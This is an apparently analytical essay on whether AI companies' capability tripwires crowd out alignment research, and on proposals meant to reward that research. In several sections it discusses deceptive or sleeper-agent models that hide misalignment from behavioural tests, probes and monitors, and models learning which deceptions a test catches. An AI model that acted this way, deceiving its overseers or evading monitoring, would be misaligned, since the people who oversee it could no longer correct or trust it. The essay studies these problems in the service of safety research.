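A growing alignment team does not disprove displacement. Suppose a company with a tripwire increases its alignment staff from 50 to 70, while a similar company without one goes from 50 to 90. If the two would otherwise have grown alike, the tripwire has cost the first company 20 alignment researchers, even though it has more than before. In general, the estimated effect is

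D = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀),

where A₀ and A₁ are the alignment staff before and after at the company with the tripwire, and B₀ and B₁ are the same for the company without one. In the example, D is −20.

It is hard to find a similar company without tripwires for comparison. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all adopted them within about a year of one another, and the large developers without published frameworks are very different companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to early June. One grade, for "existential safety", covered a company's strategy for very advanced AI, its technical safety research and its internal controls. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. The other six failed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which have no published framework.

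So the companies with the most developed tripwires also did best on the subject that tripwires supposedly lead them to neglect. This is only weak evidence against displacement, because a company that worries about AI risk is likely both to write a framework and to hire alignment researchers. Meta and xAI also have frameworks, but they got failing grades. The grades measure results as well as effort, so a D+ could mean a company neglected the problem or worked hard on something nobody knows how to solve.

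Universities are another possible comparison, since they have no models for a tripwire to hold back. If company research had moved towards safeguards while university research moved towards alignment, that would support the critics. But companies hire from universities and collaborate with them, so a tripwire could affect research at both, and the comparison would still leave out unpublished work.

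Following individual researchers avoids some of these problems. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists Meg Tong and Jesse Mu among the people working on safeguards. Both co-wrote *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Delaney and colleagues cite for its finding that models trained to be deceptive generally stay deceptive after safety training. So at least two people who worked on safeguards had done alignment research shortly before. This adds a little to Karnofsky's statement that the classifier researchers would otherwise have done something else. It doesn't show that they gave up alignment work for the classifiers, or for how long, and two people are far too few to estimate an effect across a company.

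Some alignment programmes have grown for reasons that have little to do with capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from spring 2025, proposes that developers train a model as well as they can and audit it with many different methods. If they find signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause and retrain from an earlier stage. They would also keep monitoring the model after release. According to the essay, this idea had already shaped major parts of Anthropic's safety research. The company was setting up a team to test models for misalignment, had recently founded another to improve the tests, and was still hiring for its work on deliberately misaligned models and on control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do).

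The essay justifies the programme on grounds of urgency, since models might automate much of AI research within a couple of years and a full science of alignment could take many more. That concern overlaps with the AI research thresholds in Anthropic's RSP, so the programme may not be wholly independent of the policy. But anyone who expected powerful AI that soon would have had a reason to start the programme even without the policy.

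The same urgency could reduce fundamental research even without a tripwire. The essay argues that alignment theory is unlikely, in the short term, to predict reliably whether an attempt to align a model will work. Its approach "largely gives up" on confident, principled arguments for safety in favour of trial and error. It also acknowledges that its methods would probably begin to fail with systems that reason much better than people, and expresses hope that AI researchers will be able to help by then. If Anthropic's alignment staff have moved from fundamental to applied work since 2025, their own forecasts may explain the change better than the RSP does.

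### An argument under a job advertisement

In September 2025 Dave Orr, who had recently left Google DeepMind to lead Anthropic's Safeguards team, advertised for machine-learning experts in *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. Applicants didn't need experience in safety. Orr gave the activation of ASL-3 as a reason for hiring. The team's classifiers checked every turn of every conversation with Claude Opus, and helpful answers were hard to tell from dangerous ones, especially in computer security.

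A commenter replied that most people who could do this job could do something better, such as working on misalignment. The commenter gave several reasons:

- Misuse is a smaller risk than misalignment.
- Misuse through a company's own service is much closer to being solved, or at least to having a cheap solution.
- Safeguards on that service do nothing about stolen models, or about models with public weights, which were perhaps 6 to 12 months behind the best ones.
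- Most of the remaining risk comes from other companies' models, and work at Anthropic probably wouldn't make those any safer, while alignment research might.

The point about tractability has held up fairly well. Anthropic's classifiers now need far less compute to run, although experts still find ways past the best defences. One more talented researcher may add less to a problem that is already on its way to being solved.

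The last point was too pessimistic. Orr agreed that alignment was extremely important but said that good safeguards at one company put pressure on the others, and that Anthropic's work had influenced Orr's own at Google DeepMind. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic would keep publishing its methods so that other companies could copy them. Orr said it planned to, and Anthropic published the cheaper classifier design a few months later.

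Another commenter argued that the main reason to work on safeguards was that the methods, and perhaps the policies and politics around them, could also apply to misalignment. In this commenter's view, a safeguards researcher who deliberately looked for such applications might contribute as much as a member of Anthropic's alignment team doing fairly thoughtful work. But the commenter still advised people who cared most about misalignment to join the alignment team unless they were unusually well suited to safeguards.

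So even in the most favorable outside argument for safeguards in this exchange, they are second best for reducing misalignment. In an older debate on the same question, a defender of research on resisting attacks thought it should make up no more than 5–10% of safety-focused researchers' work. The defender expected the field to grow to thousands of people and thought interpretability and oversight would not supply enough problems for all of them to work on.

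### Do safeguards help with misalignment?

The best evidence for transfer between safeguards and alignment research is the probe, which Anthropic's production classifiers use to check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes probes as a way to quickly build monitors for hidden goals and other signs of misalignment. The monitors OpenAI built during its 2026 slowdown have a two-stage design similar to that of Anthropic's classifiers, but they look for misbehaviour by the model itself.

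OpenAI has not said that it took the idea from misuse filters, so this is evidence that one design can serve both purposes, and weaker evidence that work on one led to the other. Interpretability research has probably also helped safeguards. Probes are a common tool in that research, and Anthropic's safeguards became much cheaper once engineers used them. This looks like the case in Holmström and Milgrom's model where rewarding one task also helps the other.

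The teams also depend on each other in practice. *Putting up Bumpers* says that Anthropic's alignment plan relies directly on work by its Safeguards and Interpretability teams. A system that can check millions of conversations, send the worrying ones to a person and block an answer in time is useful whether the danger comes from the user or the model.

Transfer is harder where researchers do not know what to look for. They can write down what a weapons classifier should block, but to train a probe for deception they need examples where they know the model was deceiving someone. They can create these by training a model to deceive, but a model that learned to deceive on its own might use different internal processes. The probe might then miss the deception, and researchers would have no known answers to check its results against. So safeguards are likely to help most with monitoring current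 models and least with systems whose bad behaviour nobody can recognise.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* reports a broader doubt from its expert panel, that "detection is not prevention". It lists Anthropic's classifiers among several constructive attempts at existential safety, but the panel found these attempts "entirely inadequate". It recommends that Anthropic take prevention as seriously as interpretability and detection. A monitor that catches a misaligned model gives staff a chance to stop it, but they still have to work out how to train an aligned one.

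### Did evaluation absorb the talent?

Habryka made a much wider claim about displacement in reply to Karnofsky's account of the new RSP. He argued that in about 2023 people worried about AI had to choose between pressing for immediate limits on AI development and asking for commitments that would take effect later if certain conditions were met. He said most chose the commitments, which required tests for those conditions, so evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo became the most prestigious places to work. Habryka thought this choice had influenced where people in AI safety went more than any other decision. He estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and money had moved to plans of this kind, and he called the effort a huge waste.

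Others in the discussion disputed both the timing and the size. A supporter of RSPs said that interest in evaluations came before if-then commitments, that evaluations were useful without them, and that most safety researchers worked on neither. Another commenter pointed to organisations that had kept working on misalignment. Habryka had also said that most safety work at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 was organised around the RSP. When challenged, he reduced this to perhaps 15–20% of the company's work and accepted that other concerns drove most of the rest.

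The 60% figure has little support in the published record. Only 55 of the 2,328 conference papers on safety were about dangerous capabilities. But evaluation organisations often publish reports on their own websites, and companies keep much of their testing private, so this count would miss a large part of any move by researchers into evaluation.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, defended its use of talent by saying that only two or three of its current employees had come from full-time technical safety jobs. A critic replied with the names of 14 people at METR who had been involved in AI safety for years. Barnes found that most of them had been students, grant-makers or policy staff, or had joined very recently, but corrected the original claim, which had been too strong. By contrast, Barnes could name about 30 people at Anthropic with years of technical safety experience. Another participant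 agreed that METR had done little harm to the supply of technical researchers but thought Anthropic had done a great deal.

Barnes also gave reasons for METR's work that do not depend on if-then commitments: someone independent should keep assessing how dangerous current models are, check companies' safety measures for problems the companies have missed, and make sure serious incidents become public. METR did some of this when its review of Anthropic's first sabotage report led the company to re-examine its training. Evaluation staff can therefore contribute to alignment, even if a tripwire first attracted them to the work.

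Barnes and Habryka were partly counting different people. Barnes counted technical researchers, while Habryka thought that people who could start organisations or explain the risks to politicians were more valuable. He most regretted losing advocacy for direct limits on AI, so his complaint only partly supports the view that tripwires hurt alignment research. Barnes's count also misses people who did not leave an alignment job to join METR but might have taken one if evaluation had been less attractive. METR hired one such person straight from an undergraduate degree and another partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science.

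## Proposals to make frameworks reward alignment research

Rules written differently might lead companies to do more alignment research, however much of it tripwires have displaced. Anthropic's affirmative case and publicly graded goals reward some alignment work, as do OpenAI's safety cases for training, though mostly work on current models. Other proposals would require a company to devote a fixed share of its resources to alignment research, explain how its model works, halt when a model misbehaves, or accept a limit shared by all the leading companies. Governments and donors can also fund the research directly.

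### A minimum share of money, staff or compute

A rule can require spending on research instead of particular results. Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

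A spending requirement suits research that may fail. In the earlier illustration, requiring the lab to solve an alignment problem created only a weak incentive, because the research would probably fail. A lab that has to spend a certain amount gets credit for every unit it spends, including on projects that fail.

It is harder to decide which research should count toward the rule. The research that Bengio and colleagues wanted includes work on honesty and interpretability, but also resistance to attack and tests for dangerous capabilities. Suppose the lab in the illustration has a total research budget of 300 units, so its 100 units of safety work are a third. If the tripwire makes it move 60 units from alignment research to safeguards, it still spends a third on safety. The rule would protect safety research from product development, but it would not stop the shift from alignment research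 to safeguards that critics worry about.

To reward alignment research, a rule would have to set a minimum for it, or even for fundamental alignment research, and somebody would have to decide which projects qualify. A company that fell short could count its training on human feedback as alignment research, even though a product team would fund that training anyway.

In a more modest proposal, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund suggest in their GovAI commentary on Anthropic's 2026 policy that the company could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the safety goals in its Roadmap. They consider this relatively cheap and think it would make the company more accountable. The commitment would have guaranteed some staff for the alignment goal while that goal existed. But it would cover only subjects for which Anthropic has goals, and since Anthropic has retired the alignment goal, it would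 now mostly guarantee staff for security and safeguards.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard already had something like a staffing minimum, and the share of staff the company reported was only just above it. One figure is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if managers treat a minimum as the target.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind. In July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI much more capable than people. The pledge was well aimed because it addressed the fundamental problem and offered compute, which alignment researchers at a company cannot easily get elsewhere.

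The Superalignment team, which was to use the compute, broke up ten months later. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024), citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI never delivered the promised share and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. When Jan Leike left, he said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

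Even if OpenAI had kept its word, the pledged compute would have become a smaller share of its total, because the pledge was a percentage of the compute secured by mid-2023. If a company reserves a fifth of today's capacity and its total capacity then doubles every year, the reserved part is 2.5% of the total after three years. OpenAI also did not publish how much compute the team had used, so outsiders had to rely on people willing to talk to a reporter.

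Embedded evaluators could fix the second problem. Amodei has proposed that companies take in these outsiders, who would have access similar to an employee's, and writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. An evaluator who can see the company's computing records could confirm that alignment researchers got their share of computing power, but it is much harder to confirm that they did anything useful with it.

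A company can also move researchers to alignment without a rule requiring it. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei giving better alignment as one of the main reasons for Anthropic's six-week delay. A commenter, Roger Dearnaley, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

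These people came from outside the safety teams, which is much better for alignment research than moving staff between kinds of safety work. But without a required minimum share, nothing obliges Anthropic to keep them on alignment research once the delay ends.

### Permission that depends on understanding the model

In 2023, Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who later defended the company's policy rewrite, proposed requiring developers to show that they understand their models. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* begins with his concern that behavioural tests work much better for capabilities than for alignment. *When can we trust model evaluations?* returns to this point.

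If a model is hiding its skill at chemistry, developers can train it on chemistry problems. Training penalises every wrong answer, so the skill will be hard to keep hiding. But a model that is only pretending to be aligned gives the same answers as an aligned model would, so training has nothing to penalise.

Someone testing for deception therefore has to catch a capable model that is trying to hide it. Hubinger thinks this could be harder than training a model that never becomes deceptive. If passing a behavioural test came to count as being safe, companies would have little reason to try to prevent deception during training, even if that were easier.

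Under Hubinger's rule, a developer would have to show examiners, before continuing, that it knows what sort of model it has trained and why training produced that sort. The requirement would become stricter as the model became more capable, so the rule would still need capability tests. Hubinger did not want to prescribe interpretability or any other method. Of all the proposals, this one would most directly reward fundamental alignment research, and Hubinger hoped it could "channel a huge amount of effort towards understanding models".

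The difficulty is that nobody knows how to examine a developer's understanding, as Hubinger acknowledged. Hubinger considered several existing techniques and found that a developer could pass each of them without understanding very much:

- **Causal scrubbing.** Researchers say which parts of a model produce some behaviour, scramble the rest, and see whether the behaviour survives. This shows that the parts they named are sufficient, but not that all of them are necessary. A developer could pass by naming the entire model.
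- **Auditing games.** Auditors try to pick out models that other researchers have deliberately made misaligned, as Bowman did with the three saboteurs. A good result shows that the auditors' tools can tell models apart, but it doesn't show that anyone understands the particular model awaiting release.
- **Prediction.** The developer forecasts how the model will behave in new situations. It could do this by training a similar model and watching what happens, which takes no insight at all.

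Prediction also fails in the most important case, that of a deceptive model. The model might behave well until it sees something testers cannot show it, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. Examiners could not learn what it would do then from successful predictions on ordinary tasks. Hubinger concluded that a good standard would have to cover the worst case, since a developer can explain a model's average behaviour well and still miss a rare disaster.

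Some of these loopholes may be fixable. A commenter described work at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, on a version of causal scrubbing that penalises long explanations, so naming the entire model as the explanation would score badly. It also lets an adversary restore parts of the model classed as unimportant in the explanation, to test whether they change the result.

Hubinger added two ideas in the discussion. One was to ask the developer to remove a fault only by taking examples out of the training data. Developers would have to know which data caused the fault, whereas anyone can train against a fault once they have seen it. Retraining a leading model each time would cost far too much, so somebody would need a cheaper approximation. The other was to require an explanation after each failure. A developer that had correctly explained every failure so far would have met a fairly high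 standard, although this would not help if the next failure were a catastrophe.

No company has made a release depend on a test of understanding. The closest thing to a trial is in OpenAI's September guidelines, which call for investigations into the root cause of a serious case of misalignment.

The easiest way for a developer to satisfy such a rule without making progress would be to give a plausible explanation of why a model misbehaved. The developer knows the training history far better than any examiner, and the explanation can be wrong in ways that only another expensive experiment would reveal. Examiners would probably need the right to choose and request that experiment.

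### Stopping when a model misbehaves

Most tripwires respond to a model's capabilities. A rule could instead require a company to halt development when a model's behavior shows signs of misalignment, and to resume only after dealing with them.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what a cautious person would have promised in 2020. It suggests a promise to pause if AI showed what looked like deception or misalignment, broke out of containment in a toy example, or became somewhat agentic, meaning able to pursue goals by itself. The last condition is a capability, so the list is not purely about misalignment. The paper argues that because AI has since met all of these conditions or come close, companies should act as if they had made the promise. They should pause until safety researchers at least agree on which protections are needed, and then put those protections in place.

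The proposal addresses a real weakness in tripwires. People get used to each new step, and a company that rewrites its conditions every year can always set them just beyond the current model. A list written in advance, or as if in advance, keeps the conditions fixed. Supporters answer doubts about whether models really crossed these lines by arguing that a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof.

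But hindsight also gives reasons to doubt the rule. Someone writing in 2020 might have expected the first deceptive models to be far more dangerous than they were, and might have written a different rule after seeing that a model can deceive in a test and still be too unreliable to do much harm. The condition for resuming is also very hard to meet, because safety researchers disagree about whether to pause, how likely catastrophe is and which research is worth doing. A company that waited for them to agree could wait for years, while one that wanted to resume could consult only the researchers likely to approve.

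A trigger based on misbehaviour would reward whatever lets the company resume, whether that is research into causes or training that removes the visible symptom. METR warned Anthropic that such training might teach the model to hide its intentions.

The rule would also penalise companies for auditing thoroughly, because a thorough company would halt more often than a careless one with the same model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a halt costs the company 600, and one more month of auditing has a 5% chance of finding the misbehaviour that triggers a halt. The extra month then costs the company 30 in expectation, plus the auditors' time.

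Capability tripwires have this problem too, since Karnofsky felt pressure to judge that models were below the thresholds. But a capability that customers pay for is hard to hide, while a rare act of deception can go unnoticed if nobody looks for it. The rule would therefore need to require a fixed amount of auditing, preferably by outsiders, so that the company could not lower its risk of a halt by auditing less.

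OpenAI's 2026 slowdown was close to a test of this rule, but its leaders had not written a trigger in advance. The episode therefore shows that a company will sometimes stop because of misbehaviour, but doesn't show that a rule can make a company stop. Most of the work OpenAI described was on containment and monitoring.

A rule that makes a company stop when its model misbehaves works better if it also specifies what the company must learn before restarting. Hubinger's suggestion that developers explain each failure would supply that condition, and the company could restart only after explaining the misbehaviour.

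### A limit that companies share

OpenAI proposed a common limit in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the idea in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and the company's leaders took it up eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. When a language model reads a document, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the token that actually comes next had probability pᵢ, the model's average loss over N tokens is

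L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ,

and perplexity is the exponential of L. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if two tokens were equally likely. Lower numbers are better. Pachocki calls L "log-perplexity" and expects "further transformative capabilities" when it reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes a proposal for companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects chain-of-thought monitoring to get worse as models improve.

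This is still a tripwire, because a level of ability triggers the requirement. Unusually, it requires a research result that nobody has yet achieved. A replacement for reading a model's reasoning would probably have to come from interpretability or something equally fundamental. If a company needed such a replacement to be allowed to train its next model, fundamental alignment research would be worth about as much to it as the classifiers were in 2025.

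The version OpenAI published on 30 November is looser. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes its second principle, that a company should have to demonstrate "that sufficient safeguards are in place" before moving past each threshold. A sandbox or a set of misuse filters could satisfy that wording. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which keeps some of Pachocki's idea. But Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, and OpenAI's post doesn't give a first limit, name anyone who would check it, or specify what would happen to a company that broke it.

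The limit should last longer if all the leading companies share it. Anthropic dropped its hardest conditions partly because it expected competitors to carry on without it, and OpenAI argues that cautious companies need common rules so that they don't fall behind. It says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". If every leading company has to meet the same condition, none gains by abandoning it first, at least while each can see that the others are complying.

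Sharing also weakens the reward for research. Suppose three companies are waiting at the limit, and any one of them can lift it for all three by reaching the milestone and publishing its method. If each of one company's two rivals has a 30% chance of doing so this year, there is a 49% chance that neither will. The company's own success then makes a difference only about half the time, so its research is worth about half as much to it. A company could keep its method secret to avoid this, but then the others might train equally capable models without the better monitoring. Joint funding of the research would be better.

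People have argued more about the choice of perplexity than about the milestone. Anthropic's tokens are shorter than OpenAI's, so its models need more of them for the same text. Davidmanheim points out that this lowers Anthropic's loss per token and makes its models look closer to any fixed limit. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token and the one that splits it into 1,400 has a loss of 0.50. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that an adjustment would be easy.

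Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had more basic objections, although he welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. That is the closest thing yet to a trial of shared measurement. But loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses what the model learns in that stage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

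Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat. Small changes in training can make the loss look worse while leaving the model just as capable, so a company could use them to stay within the limit. In the discussion of Davidmanheim's post, the commenter Zach Stein-Perlman made the same objection, while Davidmanheim thought most other measures would be even easier to game.

The objection most relevant to alignment is that a rule restricting only the first stage of training would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to give alignment research time to catch up could therefore make misalignment worse. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, how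 well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

Some of these measures exist already. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released OpenAI's tests for how well a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, with code for a score called g-mean². The score multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor flags by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the good ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. A shared limit could require a minimum score.

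A company could raise the score by making its model's reasoning easier to read in general, which would be real progress, or only on tasks like those in the tests. Like probes for deception, the tests also depend on cases in which researchers already know the model misbehaved.

Reaching the milestone might also take longer than companies are willing to wait. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that high confidence in aligning superintelligent AI is more than a year or two away, even with AI speeding up the research, and that getting to very low risk would take many years of slowdown. If so, a limit that lasts until researchers have solved the problem is a long pause, and companies will face the same pressure to rewrite it that Anthropic did. Stein-Perlman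 would rather cap the computing power that companies can use, or require them to wait before deploying new models. Such rules are easier to check, but they only give researchers more time to work on alignment and don't reward anyone for doing it.

### Grants, prizes and independent institutes

Outside funding can support alignment research without making it a condition for release. One argument for this comes from Holmström and Milgrom's model, in which an employer can give an easily measured task and a hard-to-measure task to different people, so that a strong reward for the first does not pull anyone away from the second. Similarly, a company under a tripwire would build classifiers, and a university group with a grant would study problems that no release depends on.

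The UK AI Security Institute started its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million in funding, offering grants of up to £1 million and free computing for some projects. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with contributions from OpenAI, Microsoft and others, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects. If a researcher costs £200,000 a year including overheads, £27 million pays for 135 researcher-years. That is a useful amount in a field with perhaps 600 full-time technical researchers, but small compared with what AI companies spend.

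Grants suit the subjects that Delaney and colleagues thought companies would neglect, such as AI that is safe by design. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to work on this. Researchers outside the companies are at a disadvantage on other subjects, because some alignment problems appear only in the most capable models, and the companies decide who may study those models in depth.

Prizes pay only for results, so the funder risks less money on failed work. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off, offered prizes for ways of training a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. This problem is fairly central to fundamental alignment research. The center's *ELK prize results* (2022) reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in prizes.

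The contest worked because the judges could test each proposal by looking for a case in which training would instead produce a model that tells people what they would believe. This let them reward partial progress, such as an idea that overcame a known objection. None of the proposals solved the problem, and a contest that pays for ideas on paper can do little for research that needs months of experiments on large models.

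A company funding outside research has no gate to pass, so it cannot cheat as it could under the other designs. But a few million pounds costs a large developer very little, and it may be tempted to use the donation as an excuse to do less research in-house. OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for outside alignment research in December 2023, the year of its 20% pledge. Researchers can also relabel their existing work as alignment research, a long-standing problem for funders of fashionable subjects.

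Outside funding does not change a company's own incentives. When a grant produces a better way to detect deception, a company has a reason to adopt it only if its customers or leaders demand it or a rule requires it.

### Can anyone judge the research?

All these designs depend on somebody being able to recognise good alignment research. An inspector has to decide whether a project counts towards a minimum share, an examiner has to decide whether an explanation is correct, and a grant committee has to decide which proposals to fund. A classifier is easier to assess because red-teamers can test it by attacking it.

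*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models make such judgments by having them choose the better of two safety research proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, and the paper estimates that humans would agree 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points either way, so its true accuracy may be barely above chance. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) describes a rerun in which newer models did no better. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

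Even 77% accuracy in judging would create a rather weak incentive. Suppose two teams compete for a £1 million grant, and one can improve its proposal from the worse of the two to the better. If the judge picks the better proposal 77% of the time, the improvement raises that team's chance of winning from 23% to 77%, which is worth £540,000. If the judge is right 60% of the time, the improvement is worth £200,000. As judging gets noisier, spending the time on another application instead becomes more worthwhile.

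Panels of judges help. If three judges are each right 77% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 87% of the time. But experts who trained together and read the same papers will tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of them helps less. The labels in *TASTE* are also expert opinions, so a judge who agrees with them is only as reliable as those experts. Nobody can yet check which alignment proposals would work on systems that haven't been built.

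Researchers do much better when they can measure the problem. In the same month, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents working at Anthropic had reduced ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (flattering users). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If this result holds for larger models, much applied alignment work could soon become inexpensive.

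If companies could have agents do measured alignment work, that work would no longer compete with safeguards for scarce researchers. Companies would also find it much easier to meet conditions about measured failures, so those conditions might stop rewarding difficult work.

The success may not extend to the rest of alignment because the agents had a score to improve. With a score, an agent can try hundreds of methods and keep whatever works. Without one, it has to judge whether an idea is promising, which is the ability that *TASTE* found lacking. The essay *can we safely automate alignment research*, which is about AI that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, takes evaluation as its first problem for this reason. It considers the problem even for AI systems that are not working against people.

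Trying hundreds of methods also makes some look effective by chance. Suppose 100 methods do nothing, and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best of the 100 will appear to reduce the failure by about five points. Researchers can catch this mistake by running a new test, but only if they know how to test for the failure.

Agents can reduce the kinds of deception that a test detects, and a small open model probably isn't hiding much from its testers. With a more capable model, a falling deception score could mean that the model deceives people less or that it has learned which deceptions the test catches. Human researchers would also struggle to tell these apart, so faster research using the same measurements would not help.

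Paying for better measurements might help. Somebody had to define each of the ten failures and find a way to test for it before the agents could begin, and agents can work on more failures as more become measurable. A grant committee could reward a new test more easily than a new theory, because others can try the test on models with a known fault. If a model conceals a fault from everyone, though, researchers would first have to find an example of it that they could trust.
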